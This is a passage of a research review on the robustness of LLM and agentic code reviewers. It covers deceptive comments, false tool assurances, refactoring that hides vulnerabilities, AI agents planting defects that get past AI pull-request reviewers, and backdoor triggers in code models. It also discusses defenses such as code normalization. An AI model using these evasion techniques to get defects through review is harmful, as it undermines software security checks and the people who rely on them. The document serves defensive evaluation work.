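On this benchmark, the misleading comments had no large average effect on detection. Depending on the model, detection was between about 4 points lower and 5 points higher with the comments, and McNemar's test found no significant change for any model. In total, the eight models missed 48 defects they had caught without the comments and caught 53 they had missed.

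A modest effect on a single model could still have gone unnoticed. If a model had lost five defects and gained none, the p-value would have been 0.063, so a true 5-point decline would usually not have been significant at the 0.05 level. The estimates for the weaker models are less certain because so many of their verdicts changed. Llama's 12 losses and 11 gains are compatible with anything from a 10-point drop to an 8-point rise.

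The weaker models lost many individual detections, even though the net changes were small. With misleading comments added, Llama missed 12 of the 72 defects it had caught without them, an evasion rate of 17%. The rate was 23% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 1% for Claude. But Thornton ran each combination only once, at a temperature above zero, and did not rerun the uncommented code for comparison. Gains were about as numerous as losses, which suggests that randomness caused many of the changes. It is harder to attribute one case to chance, in which three commercial models missed a flaw in a Java authorization routine only when the deceptive comment was present.

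The scoring could also have hidden some losses. A model that merely repeats a comment's mention of a vulnerability can get credit for finding it. Thornton argues that this bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to both versions, but a model reading uncommented code has no comment to repeat. In an audit of 74 responses, Thornton found one false credit of this kind among the 14 responses to the elaborate comments. Thornton doesn't give a rate for the simpler comments used in the main comparison.

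### Why some comments seemed to help

A selection effect at first made the elaborate comments appear to improve detection by 2 to 11 points. Thornton had added them to the first 30 samples in the set, which included no Java, the language in which the models did worst. Without any comments, the commercial models caught 98.0% of the defects in those 30 samples and 90.5% in the other 70. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 93% of the defects in the full set but all of those in the first 30 samples, so it would have appeared to gain 7 points even if the comments had changed none of its verdicts.

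When Thornton compared results on the same 30 samples, elaborate comments had an effect close to zero. This is only weak evidence that they are harmless. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini already caught all 30 defects, so they could not improve. A model would have had to lose at least six detections, or 20 percentage points, for the change to be significant.

### Defects the models missed anyway

Most of the commercial models missed certain defects even when the code had no comments. Four of the five missed an authentication check whose running time reveals secret information. Three missed a race condition, in which something can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Three also missed an authorization flaw in Java, where several annotations were each correct but unsafe together.

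Thornton concludes that such defects are a bigger problem than deceptive comments. That is a fair reading of these samples, since the three downloadable models missed 28% to 47% of the defects when the code had no comments. But the two problems can overlap, because the flaw that three models missed only when the deceptive comment was present also involved complex authorization logic.

### Larger effects in other experiments

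*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models are much easier to mislead when they have to work out what code does. The study asked 17 models to predict the output of Python programs, using 1,279 questions from two existing collections. Altering the programs reduced performance by 23.2% on average, or by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

Thornton attributes the 23.2% to misleading text, but half of the weight in that average comes from structural rewriting, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. An earlier version of the study by Lam and colleagues gives the separate results:

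| Change to the program | Loss when answering directly | Loss with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Several structural rewritings combined | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Comments that plainly contradict the code | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Print statements with contradictory messages | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Comments with plausible but false hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Misleading comments alone did about as much harm as the structural changes, and adding more of them did more. Telling the models to ignore comments barely helped when the models answered directly. On one collection, GPT-4o scored 64.5% without misleading comments and 45.7% with contradictory ones. The instruction raised the score only to 45.9%.

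These results do not carry over directly to code review. A model that predicts an output must get every step right, while a reviewer may need to notice only one unsafe line. Even a small change to the task affected the results. When Lam and colleagues asked models for an input that would produce a given output, contradictory comments raised average performance by about 4%. Many inputs can be correct, and they found that the comments happened to suggest shortcuts to a valid one. The 17 models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are much weaker than current ones.

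Two studies of vulnerability detection are closer to Thornton's, although both placed false or irrelevant statements beside the code instead of in comments. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes presented as the output of a static-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary check was present. These notes lowered detection by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations, and the drop was significant for five of the 11 model configurations. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy on repaired functions.

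The size of the effect varied between sets of code. In Liu and Gao's combined results for DeepSeek's chat model, covering 290 vulnerable functions, false assurances reduced detection from 61% to 53%. A test of one model on 100 samples could easily miss a drop of that size, but Thornton's combined results for eight models show no sign of one.

Liu and Gao also looked at whether the models checked the notes. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false warnings in its answers but as few as 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it often didn't check during a review. A warning that a check is missing gives a model more reason to search the code than an assurance does.

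In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested even simpler statements. They told eight models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a function as safe or vulnerable, without giving a reason. Compared with a neutral request, the "safe" label lowered recall on C and C++ code by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had little effect on GPT-5.2, but the "vulnerable" label made that model flag fewer defects.

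### Explaining the disagreement

Adaptation accounts for part of the difference. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report that comments adjusted in response to a detector's output succeeded against four detectors more than 90% of the time, far more often than simple fixed comments. The four detectors ran on small or older models, so it is unclear how well current reviewers would resist such comments. Thornton tested only fixed comments and excluded adaptive authors, so that study does not show that reviewers can resist them. Adaptation can't explain all of the difference, because the statements used by Liu and Gao and by Shahriar and colleagues were not adjusted in response to a model's verdicts either.

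The results for optimized text are easier to reconcile. The evasions that Sun and colleagues recorded came mostly from optimizing text against a model, whereas Thornton's comments had to look believable to a human reader. An optimized string that makes no claim may well change a model's verdict even if a readable false claim does not.

Among readable comments, plausibility has no consistent effect on how much harm a comment does. In *CodeCrash*, plausible hints did less harm on average than obviously contradictory comments, especially when the models reasoned step by step. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly, its performance fell by 8.7% with contradictory comments and by 25.5% with plausible hints.

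Explaining a false claim also doesn't seem to change its effect much. Thornton's deceptive comments gave reasons and had little effect, while the bare labels tested by Shahriar and colleagues had a large one. But several models also accepted the assurances tested by Liu and Gao, which were specific claims about particular operations, so models don't seem to reject false claims more readily just because they are more detailed.

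Stronger models are often, but not always, harder to mislead. In *CodeCrash*, larger models' scores usually fell less than those of smaller models from the same family. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did better still, but o3-mini was an exception. At its high reasoning setting, it lost 13 points on one collection and 28 on the other when given plausible hints, while DeepSeek-R1 lost about 2 points and 1 point. In Thornton's test, the net effect of the comments was no more harmful for models that caught about half to three-quarters of the defects than for those that caught nine-tenths.

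Llama 3.3 is the most useful comparison because two of the studies tested it. Thornton's comments left its detection rate almost unchanged. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, its recall was about 31 points lower when the code was said to have passed an earlier check than when it was said to have failed, averaged over two wordings. Most of that gap came from the reassuring version. When one model gives such different results in two studies, the difference must come mainly from the tests themselves.

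The code is the most likely reason. Thornton wrote the samples for the benchmark, typically 15 to 60 lines each, and static-analysis tools could detect every defect in them. The other two studies used functions from real projects, on which models did much worse. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, where half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, only 49% to 55% of the models' alarms were correct, about what guessing would achieve. A model that cannot tell from the code whether a function is safe has little basis for doubting a confident statement that it is.

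Shahriar and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation. A supposed earlier verdict shifted recall by an average of 17 points for defects that require reasoning about the program's state, such as using memory after the program has released it. The shift was about 10 points for defects with a recognizable pattern.

They also found that recall and the false alarm rate moved by almost equal amounts. The labels made models more or less willing to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones. Thornton tested no sound code, so could not have detected a change in false alarms. If most defects are obvious, a model can become less willing to flag code without missing many of them, and the main effect will be fewer false alarms.

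The position of the false statement may also matter. A model may give more weight to a tool's report or a prior verdict in its instructions than to a comment by the code's author. Position alone cannot explain the disagreement, since the adaptive comments tested by Wu and Nita-Rotaru were inside the code. An evaluator could measure the effect of position by placing the same false statement once in a comment and once in the accompanying notes, using both defects the reviewer always catches and defects it catches only sometimes. Including repaired versions of the same functions would show whether the statement also changes the false alarm rate.

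## How agents that read whole repositories cope with rewritten code

Tools and access to a whole repository make models less sensitive to rewritten code on some tasks, but do not remove the weakness seen in single-function tests. When researchers rewrote the surrounding code, the success rate of agents repairing a reported fault fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, but agents that had to find a vulnerability without a description lost more than a third of their successes.

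### Finding vulnerabilities in refactored code

When Zhu and colleagues gave an agent neighboring versions of the same project, it found a vulnerability in one version and missed it in the next, although the developers had only done routine maintenance in between. To study this systematically, the researchers extracted recurring edits from about 2,000 real C and C++ commits and kept the 21 most frequent patterns, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. A language model then applied each pattern to whole codebases without taking the vulnerability into account, so the edits resemble a developer's ordinary cleanup.

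The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. An agent received the code but no description of the defect, and had to produce a proof-of-concept exploit that crashed the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. It could spend up to $2 or 100 steps on each task. The researchers tested six combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that lets a model open files and run commands:

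| Model and harness | Success on original code | Mean success after rewriting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 63% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 53% | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 38% |

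Average success across the six combinations fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Six standard synthetic rewritings, the kind used in most earlier robustness tests, lowered the same agent's success only to 49.7% on average. The two agents with the highest original success rates had the largest proportional drops, so greater ability did not bring greater robustness.

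The agents were not clearly more fragile than the detectors that Li, Qi and colleagues tested, although these losses look larger. The detectors' balanced accuracy fell by at most 15.8% on average, but the worst of those rewritings removed about half of a typical small detector's advantage over guessing. That is the fairer comparison, because an agent gains almost nothing by guessing.

In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 plain models and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, on code in four programming languages, using 19 kinds of rewriting. The agents found more vulnerabilities than the plain models, but rewriting still improved their results in some cases and worsened them in others.

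The way Zhu and colleagues chose their tasks probably exaggerates the loss. They kept only vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had already found in the original code within 20 minutes, using a higher reasoning setting. If versions of a program differ in difficulty roughly at random, this procedure picks originals that happen to be easy, and almost any other version will look harder. One of their results fits this explanation. On four tasks, they applied several of the patterns in reverse, for example by moving shared code back to the places that use it. Success fell from 50% to between 0% and 33%, so edits in both directions made the vulnerabilities harder to find. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edit matters more than its direction, which may also be true.

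The number of tasks is also uncertain. An appendix describes 186 selected tasks, but a table of edit sizes lists only 17 or 18 samples per pattern, and the success rates on the original code are all consistent with 20 tasks run three times each. If the sample was that small, the size of the loss could be quite different on other software. It is more certain that rewriting the code lowers success, because average success fell for all six combinations, and for three of them none of the 21 patterns raised it.

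### Larger budgets, more reasoning and repeated runs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a larger budget helps an agent cope with rewritten code. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on six of the more damaging patterns, and it succeeded about 30% of the time at the standard budget. Success rose to about 42% with a $4 budget and did not improve further with $8. Success on the original code stayed at 63.3% throughout, so the larger budget closed a little over a third of the gap.

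More reasoning helped the agent much less on rewritten code than on the original. Its success on the original code rose from 20% with no reasoning to 63.3% at the high setting, but no setting took it above 33.2% on the rewritten code. All of these runs had the same $2 budget, and at the maximum setting reasoning used up so much of it that success fell to 58.3% even on the original code. Zhu and colleagues do not report a test of maximum reasoning with a larger budget, which an organization that could afford it would try.

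Other studies give little reason to expect that reasoning alone will help. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model configurations on rewritten versions of 16 security puzzles, in which an agent has to recover a secret from a small program. Switching from minimal to high reasoning barely changed the success rates. Li, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than other models on the original code but were more sensitive to rewriting.

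The gap stayed almost the same when Zhu and colleagues repeated each task up to nine times, so unlucky runs do not explain it either. But this test measures the average run, so it does not show whether running an agent nine times and acting on any success would recover some of the missed vulnerabilities. Letting the agent rewrite the code before analyzing it also did little to close the gap.

The failed runs suggest why extra resources have a limited effect. The researchers examined 109 failed runs on rewritten code, and the agent ran out of budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it stopped after producing an exploit that did not work, even though it had a script for testing its exploits. Failed runs also generated less text than successful ones, averaging about 7,100 tokens against 8,700. The proportions may differ on other tasks, since these runs cover only six, which the researchers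 selected because the agent usually failed on them after rewriting.

For a reviewer, a wrong exploit is more dangerous than an exhausted budget. A system can easily detect when an agent has run out of money and pass the change to a person, but an agent that stops early after following a false lead may look as though it has finished. Teams that use such agents should treat a failed exploit as an unfinished review, never as evidence that the code is sound.

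### Repairing reported faults

Mahmud and colleagues found much smaller losses when agents had to repair a fault that someone had already described. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. An agent reads the issue, then finds and changes the relevant code. The repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. They combined four models with two harnesses, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, and analyzed each combination separately on the two collections, for 16 configurations in total.

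Random rewriting lowered the repair rate in 13 of the 16 configurations, by at most 6.7 points, and raised it by less than one point in the other three. Six of the declines were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 on average, so the effect is real, though small.

No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 points on the same tasks with OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest loss, 6.7 points, on SWE-bench Pro with mini-SWE agent, but it lost the least of the four models on that benchmark with OpenCode. On average, models lost less with mini-SWE agent, the simpler harness, on both benchmarks. An organization that changes its reviewer's harness should therefore repeat its tests on rewritten code, even if it keeps the same model.

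Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point average decline, and on one of them the repair rate fell by 50 points. Some other tasks became easier after rewriting, and one model's success rate on a single task rose by 55 points. Most changes on individual tasks could be due to chance, but swings this large are unlikely to be.

Rewriting the code also raised the cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified in all eight configurations, by between 4.0% and 22.9%, partly because the agents read more code at each step. An agent with enough budget can do the extra work, but if a team sets a tight spending limit for each review, the agent may miss more defects.

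Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the runs and saw some of the ways rewriting caused trouble. In one case, a search returned irrelevant code and led the agent away from the right place. In another, the agent noticed a failing test, blamed it on an odd-looking but harmless line, and submitted an incorrect repair. A reviewer could make the same mistake by treating a real warning as a side effect of unusual style.

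A smaller study supports the finding that losses in repair tasks are modest. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs for each version of the code. The rewriting renamed an average of about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, and some versions also restructured control flow and reordered methods. Neither agent's average score changed significantly. Claude Code's rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and Codex's changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points.

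However, an agent could fail to fix the fault and still score well, because Drăgoi measured the share of tests passed, including tests that the code had already passed before the repair. Scores also varied widely between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points for Codex. The study confirmed that rewriting changed the score by less than 2.5 points on 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex. Results on the remaining tasks were inconclusive.

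### Why the losses differ so much

The tasks explain part of the difference. An issue report describes what goes wrong and often contains words the agent can search for. The agents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues had no such starting point. They had to find one dangerous path in an entire codebase and then construct an input that would reach it, and a mistake at any stage was enough to make them fail. Spending limits may have made this worse, since doubling the budget recovered some of the lost successes.

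The kind of rewriting matters too. Mahmud and colleagues made local edits, such as swapping the branches of a condition, while many of the patterns that Zhu and colleagues used reorganize code across functions and files. The six synthetic rewritings in the second study help separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the task, because the agent and the task stayed the same. Under four of the six, the agent succeeded 60.8% of the time on average, 2.5 percentage points below its rate on the original code. That drop is close to the losses in issue repair, so local edits seem to do little harm even when the task is hard.

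Renaming was an exception, cutting success from 63.3% to 23.3%, an effect Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to confusing names. Mahmud and colleagues mostly replaced local variable names with synonyms, and Drăgoi had a language model choose plausible new names. As with single-function detectors, agents seem to cope much better with unfamiliar names than with misleading ones.

The amount of rewriting is a weaker explanation. Across the 21 patterns, the median number of changed lines ranged from 154 to more than 7,000, but Zhu and colleagues found no strong relation between the size of an edit and the harm it did. Combining three patterns, however, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success to 20%. Honarvar and colleagues found something similar with their puzzles. Success stayed between 81% and 96% when they inserted one kind of redundant code, with or without renaming identifiers, but dropped to 64%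 when they combined four kinds and to 56% when they also renamed identifiers. But Mahmud and colleagues also combined three kinds of edit in each repository they rewrote, so combining edits cannot be the whole explanation.

Task selection does not explain the difference, because Mahmud and colleagues also chose tasks that one of their agents had already solved in the original code. The models and programming languages differ, but the agents with the larger losses were mostly newer, so progress in models cannot explain the difference. No experiment has varied the task and the rewriting separately with the same agents, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

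### What this means for pull-request review

A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for review before merging it. Reviewing one differs from both tasks because the reviewer starts from the proposed change, which narrows where it has to look. For a small change, this should remove much of the searching that made rewritten codebases difficult, although the reviewer may still need to follow the code's connections to other files. In a large refactoring, the defect could be anywhere in the change, so the reviewer again has to search for it.

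A reviewer can also block a change after noticing a missing check, without building an input that triggers a crash. Some agents that failed in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues may have noticed the defect but been unable to exploit it. If so, the fall in success overstates how many defects a reviewer would miss.

But those agents had an advantage over a reviewer because their instructions said there was something to find. A reviewer must decide whether a change contains a defect at all, and let sound changes through. Neither study measured false alarms on sound code, so they don't show whether rewriting code would make an agentic reviewer flag more changes or fewer.

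Neither experiment asked the agents to judge the rewriting itself. A reviewer would see the old and new versions side by side, with the rewriting as part of the change. It might ask why a simple fix needed so much restructuring, or it might focus on the restructuring and overlook the defect. An evaluator can test this by submitting the same defect twice, once in a minimal change and once in a change that also contains ordinary refactoring.

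### Getting a defect through review

An author who wants to get a defect merged does not have to preserve the program's behavior. Two recent studies had AI agents take this role and used working exploits to check whether the defects survived. In *CyberDual*, three agentic reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of 1,088 defects that AI agents had planted in open-source projects. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two AI reviewers approved still-exploitable code in 20.8% and 15.7% of 159 cases within five rounds of review. Not all the changes in these studies were semantics-preserving, so the figures show how often a deliberate author succeeds but not how much rewriting contributes.

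The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because code authors in the second study could respond to the reviewer's objections. The catch rates are also hard to interpret without a matching false alarm rate, which *CyberDual* did not measure. Still, on current evidence, most individual attempts to get past an agentic reviewer fail, but enough succeed that it should not be the only barrier.

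Repeated attempts make a high catch rate less reassuring. If a reviewer catches 90% of planted defects and an author makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the project stops accepting the author's changes after catching one defect, the chance falls to 10%, because the first attempt has to succeed. Such a rule is hard to apply, because most defects are honest mistakes and a determined author can open another account. A project can at least keep a record of serious findings for each contributor and have a person review later changes from anyone who has them.

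### Human and AI authors

People can also get malicious code through review. In 2024, a developer who had contributed honestly for years placed a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, and the backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions. A literature search found no study that gave the same reviewer comparable defects from human and AI authors, so it is unclear whose defects are more likely to get through.

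Research on ordinary pull requests offers only indirect evidence. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that pull request descriptions matched the code well for both people and agents, and slightly better for agents, so a good match does not indicate a human author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The AI-generated code may have had more faults, or reviewers may have examined it more closely. Neither comparison involved deliberately hidden defects.

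The experiments with AI authors also leave out the trust that helped the xz contributor. The reviewers in *CyberDual* saw every commit under the same identity, and those in the study by Gong and colleagues judged each pull request from its code and public review history. A human maintainer who has worked with someone for years may check that person's changes less carefully. An AI reviewer that never sees the author's name avoids this risk, but it also cannot check more carefully when a contributor has a bad record.

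## Rewriting code into a standard form before review

Normalization converts code to a standard form before a model reads it, so that differently written versions of a program look alike. It can completely stop evasion that relies on rewrites a tool can undo. In published tests, it was much less effective against everyday refactoring, and it sometimes changed verdicts on code that nobody had rewritten.

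### How normalization works

These two harmless functions calculate the same ticket price:

```python
def ticket_price(age, base):
    # Children travel at half price.
    if age < 12:
        return base / 2
    else:
        return base
```

```python
def ticket_price(years, full):
    note = "standard fare"
    if not (12 > years):
        return full
    else:
        return full / 2
```

A normalizer could bring both to one form in five steps:

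1. Parse the text into a syntax tree, a structured record of the program's parts. Differences in spacing and line breaks disappear.
2. Remove inert text. The comment goes from one version, and the unused variable `note` from the other.
3. Rename consistently. The parameters become `v1` and `v2`, in the order in which they appear.
4. Simplify. The condition `not (12 > v1)` loses its `not`, and the two branches change places to compensate.
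5. Put the parts into a fixed order. If comparisons must start with the variable, `12 > v1` becomes `v1 < 12`.

Both functions now have the same text, and the reviewer reads only this version:

```python
def ticket_price(v1, v2):
    if v1 < 12:
        return v2 / 2
    else:
        return v2
```

Each step needs as much care as any other code rewriting, because reversing a comparison or swapping operands can change the code's behavior for some types. The order of the steps also matters. If a tool numbers local variables before it reorders the code, two equivalent versions may end up with different names, so the tool should repeat the steps until nothing changes.

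The project still merges the original code, and the normalized copy is only for the reviewer. The normalizing tool therefore has to record the original line and name for each part of the copy, or developers won't be able to tell what the reviewer's comments refer to.

### What it guarantees

Let N(P) be the standard form of a program P, and T(P) a rewritten version of P. If N(T(P)) = N(P) for every program and every rewriting T in some family, then a deterministic reviewer R that reads only the standard form gives both versions the same verdict, because R(N(T(P))) = R(N(P)). Combining rewritings from the family doesn't help the author, since N(T₂(T₁(P))) = N(T₁(P)) = N(P). Within that family, the evasion rate is zero and complete resistance is 100%, even against an adaptive author who knows how the normalizer works.

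If the reviewer reads the original file or the author's description of the change along with the normalized code, that text can still sway it. If its answers vary at random, normalization only makes each verdict equally likely for two versions that normalize to the same code, so the verdicts will disagree as often as those from two reviews of identical code.

The guarantee also concerns consistency, not correctness. A normalizer that turned every program into an empty file would satisfy it. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, worked out what consistency can cost in a different task, identifying who wrote a program. They put programs in the same group if the permitted rewritings connect them. A fully consistent model has to give one answer for the whole group, so its best possible accuracy is

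Σ_C max_ℓ Σ_{x in C} Pr(x, ℓ),

where C runs over the groups, ℓ over the possible authors, and Pr(x, ℓ) is the probability that a randomly chosen program is x and that ℓ wrote it. In words, the model names the most likely author of each group and is wrong about everyone else's programs in it.

Suppose two versions of a program are equally common. Ann wrote 90% of the copies of the first version and 20% of the copies of the second, and Ben wrote the rest. A model that reads the original text can name the right author 85% of the time, but anyone able to turn each version into the other can always change its answer. A model that treats the versions as one should always answer "Ann". It is right only 55% of the time, but switching versions can't change its answer.

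Rewriting code into a standard form removes stylistic evidence of who wrote it, but in principle a code reviewer loses nothing, because two programs that behave identically deserve the same verdict. The difficulty is deciding what counts as behavior. The definition Mahmud and colleagues use covers results, exceptions and external effects, but not running time. A password check that always takes the same time and one that stops at the first wrong character return the same results, but only the second leaks information about the password through its running time. If a normalizer simplified both to the same form, the reviewer could not tell them apart.

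### Why no standard form covers every rewriting

No normalizer can guarantee that two programs get the same form exactly when they behave identically. If one could, comparing forms would show whether any two programs are equivalent, and this test could be used to determine whether any program M eventually stops. A function that runs M, ignores its output and returns 0 is equivalent to one that returns 0 immediately only if M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

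A real normalizer must therefore either miss some equivalent programs, so that some rewritings can still change the reviewer's verdict, or merge some different ones, which may hide a defect. The same limit affects individual steps. A tool can easily remove code guarded by a plainly false condition, but no tool can identify all code that never runs.

### Training a model on the standard form

Normalization predates AI reviewers. In *Program normalization for removing code variations*, Wang, Su and Ma (2008) converted different constructs with the same meaning into one graph of a program's dependencies, to make programs easier to analyze and compare.

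Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in a method they call normalize-and-predict. They normalize code before both training and prediction, so the model always receives the standard form. The method raised accuracy on programs rewritten to disguise their author by as much as 70% over undefended models and 45% over adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs chosen to make it fail. Training took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training, because normalization processes each program once while adversarial training has to keep searching for harmful rewritings.

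Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues built their normalizer around the transformations that the attack used, so these results show how well normalization can work when the defender has anticipated the rewriting.

*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to pre-trained code models, normalizing both the training data and the code the model later reads. In tests on 27 combinations of three attack methods, three models and three tasks, the defense stopped 95.33% of attacks on average and was 85.86% more time-efficient than adversarial training. The remaining attacks may have succeeded because the standard form did not fully undo the rewriting or because the model would have misjudged the code anyway.

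The attacks in that study included renaming, adding inert code and substituting equivalent structures. Tian and colleagues assume that other checks will catch any edit that changes a program's behavior. That assumption is too strong for pull-request review, where an author can introduce a defect and restructure the code in the same change. Normalization may undo the restructuring that hides the defect, but the reviewer still has to find it.

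Many organizations also use a commercial model that they cannot retrain, and normalized code may be unfamiliar to it. When Li, Qi and colleagues tested neutral names, balanced accuracy barely fell, which is somewhat reassuring. But the detectors also missed more defects, so placeholder names may be a poor choice for a team that cares mainly about recall.

### Removing comments and compiler directives

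The simplest normalizers only delete text. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives, which are instructions that a C compiler carries out before it translates the program. Evasion through the three kinds of edit that depended on this text fell to zero, as the guarantee implies. Evasion through renaming and through code that never runs did not change.

Deleting comments also changed verdicts on code that nobody had rewritten. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 1,552 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions in their original form and 1,685 after the researchers removed the comments, a rise of 8.6%. This is an improvement only if false alarms did not rise by a similar amount. Such side effects could affect much of a codebase, since 57.0% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained directives.

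Removing preprocessor directives is also risky because they can determine what the program contains. One may set the size of a buffer, and another may include a block of code only in certain builds. It is safer to run the compiler's own preprocessor with the project's real settings and review the output for each version the project ships.

Thornton tested comment removal on the samples with deceptive comments and concluded that it hurts weaker models by taking away useful context. The table compares detection rates with the deceptive comments left in, with comments stripped, and on the versions that never had any:

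| Model | Deceptive comments left in | Comments stripped | No comments to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | 96.1% |

DeepSeek lost 4 points and Perplexity 1, but this is weak evidence that stripping comments harms weaker models. Average detection across the four models rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.2%, and Perplexity had the highest score on uncommented code. Code with its comments stripped should also be almost identical to the uncommented versions, yet Perplexity's scores on the two differ by 5 points. Chance or a different mix of samples could therefore explain much of the change. Removing comments seems to have helped some models and may have hurt others, so it needs testing on the particular reviewer.

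A team can avoid the choice by reviewing code both with and without comments and accepting a finding from either review. In Thornton's test this caught 96.1% of the defects. The second review doubles the cost, and some of the gain would come from any second review. It also gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm, which Thornton could not measure because the test included no sound code.

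Removing comments had little effect on an agent searching a whole repository. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 63.3% to 58.3% when Zhu and colleagues removed them, and rose to 66.7% when they only reformatted the code. The sample appears to have been only 60 runs, in which case these are differences of three runs and two runs.

### Using a language model as the normalizer

A rule-based tool can undo only the changes its designers anticipated, whereas a language model can attempt any rewrite and can choose meaningful names where a tool would insert placeholders. But the model's output depends on how the input is written, so two equivalent programs may come out differently, and text that misleads a reviewer may also mislead the model. Nor is the model guaranteed to preserve the code's behavior. It might even repair a defect while tidying the code, in which case the reviewer would approve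 the repaired copy and the project would merge the defective original.

Rewriting code before review has worked well against renaming alone. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained EP-Shield, a 7-billion-parameter model, to score how natural a program's names are on a scale from 1 to 5. The score reflects whether each name fits its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. EP-Shield then replaces the suspicious names. The researchers tested it on code whose renamed variables had already misled one of three small models. In vulnerability detection, it restored the correct verdict in 96% of cases for CodeBERT, 93% for CodeGPT and 87% for PLBART. Against a renaming method not used in its training, the figures were 99.5%, 97% and 87%, respectively.

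When Mu and colleagues treated a score of 1 or 2 as suspicious, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.9% of unaltered samples from the vulnerability dataset. Also counting a score of 3 raised this to 7.3%, and adding a score of 4 raised it to 62.3%. With only scores of 1 and 2 flagged, a mistake would usually lead only to an unnecessary change of names. The larger gap in the evidence is that all the renamings targeted the undefended models. An author who chose names with EP-Shield in mind might succeed more often.

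Language models are less reliable at standardizing structure. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, studied this for a different threat, in which someone plants examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain pattern, called a trigger. The researchers had ten language models rewrite code containing triggers into a standard style. On average, the models disrupted about 97% of triggers made of inserted material, such as odd names or dead code, but only 63% of triggers that were unusual ways to write ordinary statements.

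Rewriting disrupted between 48% and 77% of these style triggers, depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model disrupted 71% and the 72-billion-parameter model disrupted 66%. These results show that a model asked for standard code often leaves the author's choices in place. They do not measure how often code would evade an ordinary reviewer, which has not learned to respond to a trigger.

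Ye and colleagues also tried using rules to enforce a fixed style on all the code. In one experiment, this cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7% when the rule covered the kind of construct used as the trigger, but made no difference when it covered another kind. When the required style was itself the trigger, the success rate rose to 99%. A team that adopts a standard form should therefore confirm that its reviewer still catches known defects written in that form.

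Everyday refactoring is the hardest case. Zhu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite a transformed codebase before looking for the vulnerability, with a separate budget at least three times as large as the one for the search. In the most favorable condition, where they told the agent which transformation they had applied, it regained 25.9 percentage points of success on synthetic rewritings but only 3.5 on everyday refactoring, where it remained 30.1 points below its success on the original code. The 25.9-point gain is larger than the average loss across all six synthetic rewritings, 13.6 points, so it presumably reflects the few that lowered success the most, such as confusing names.

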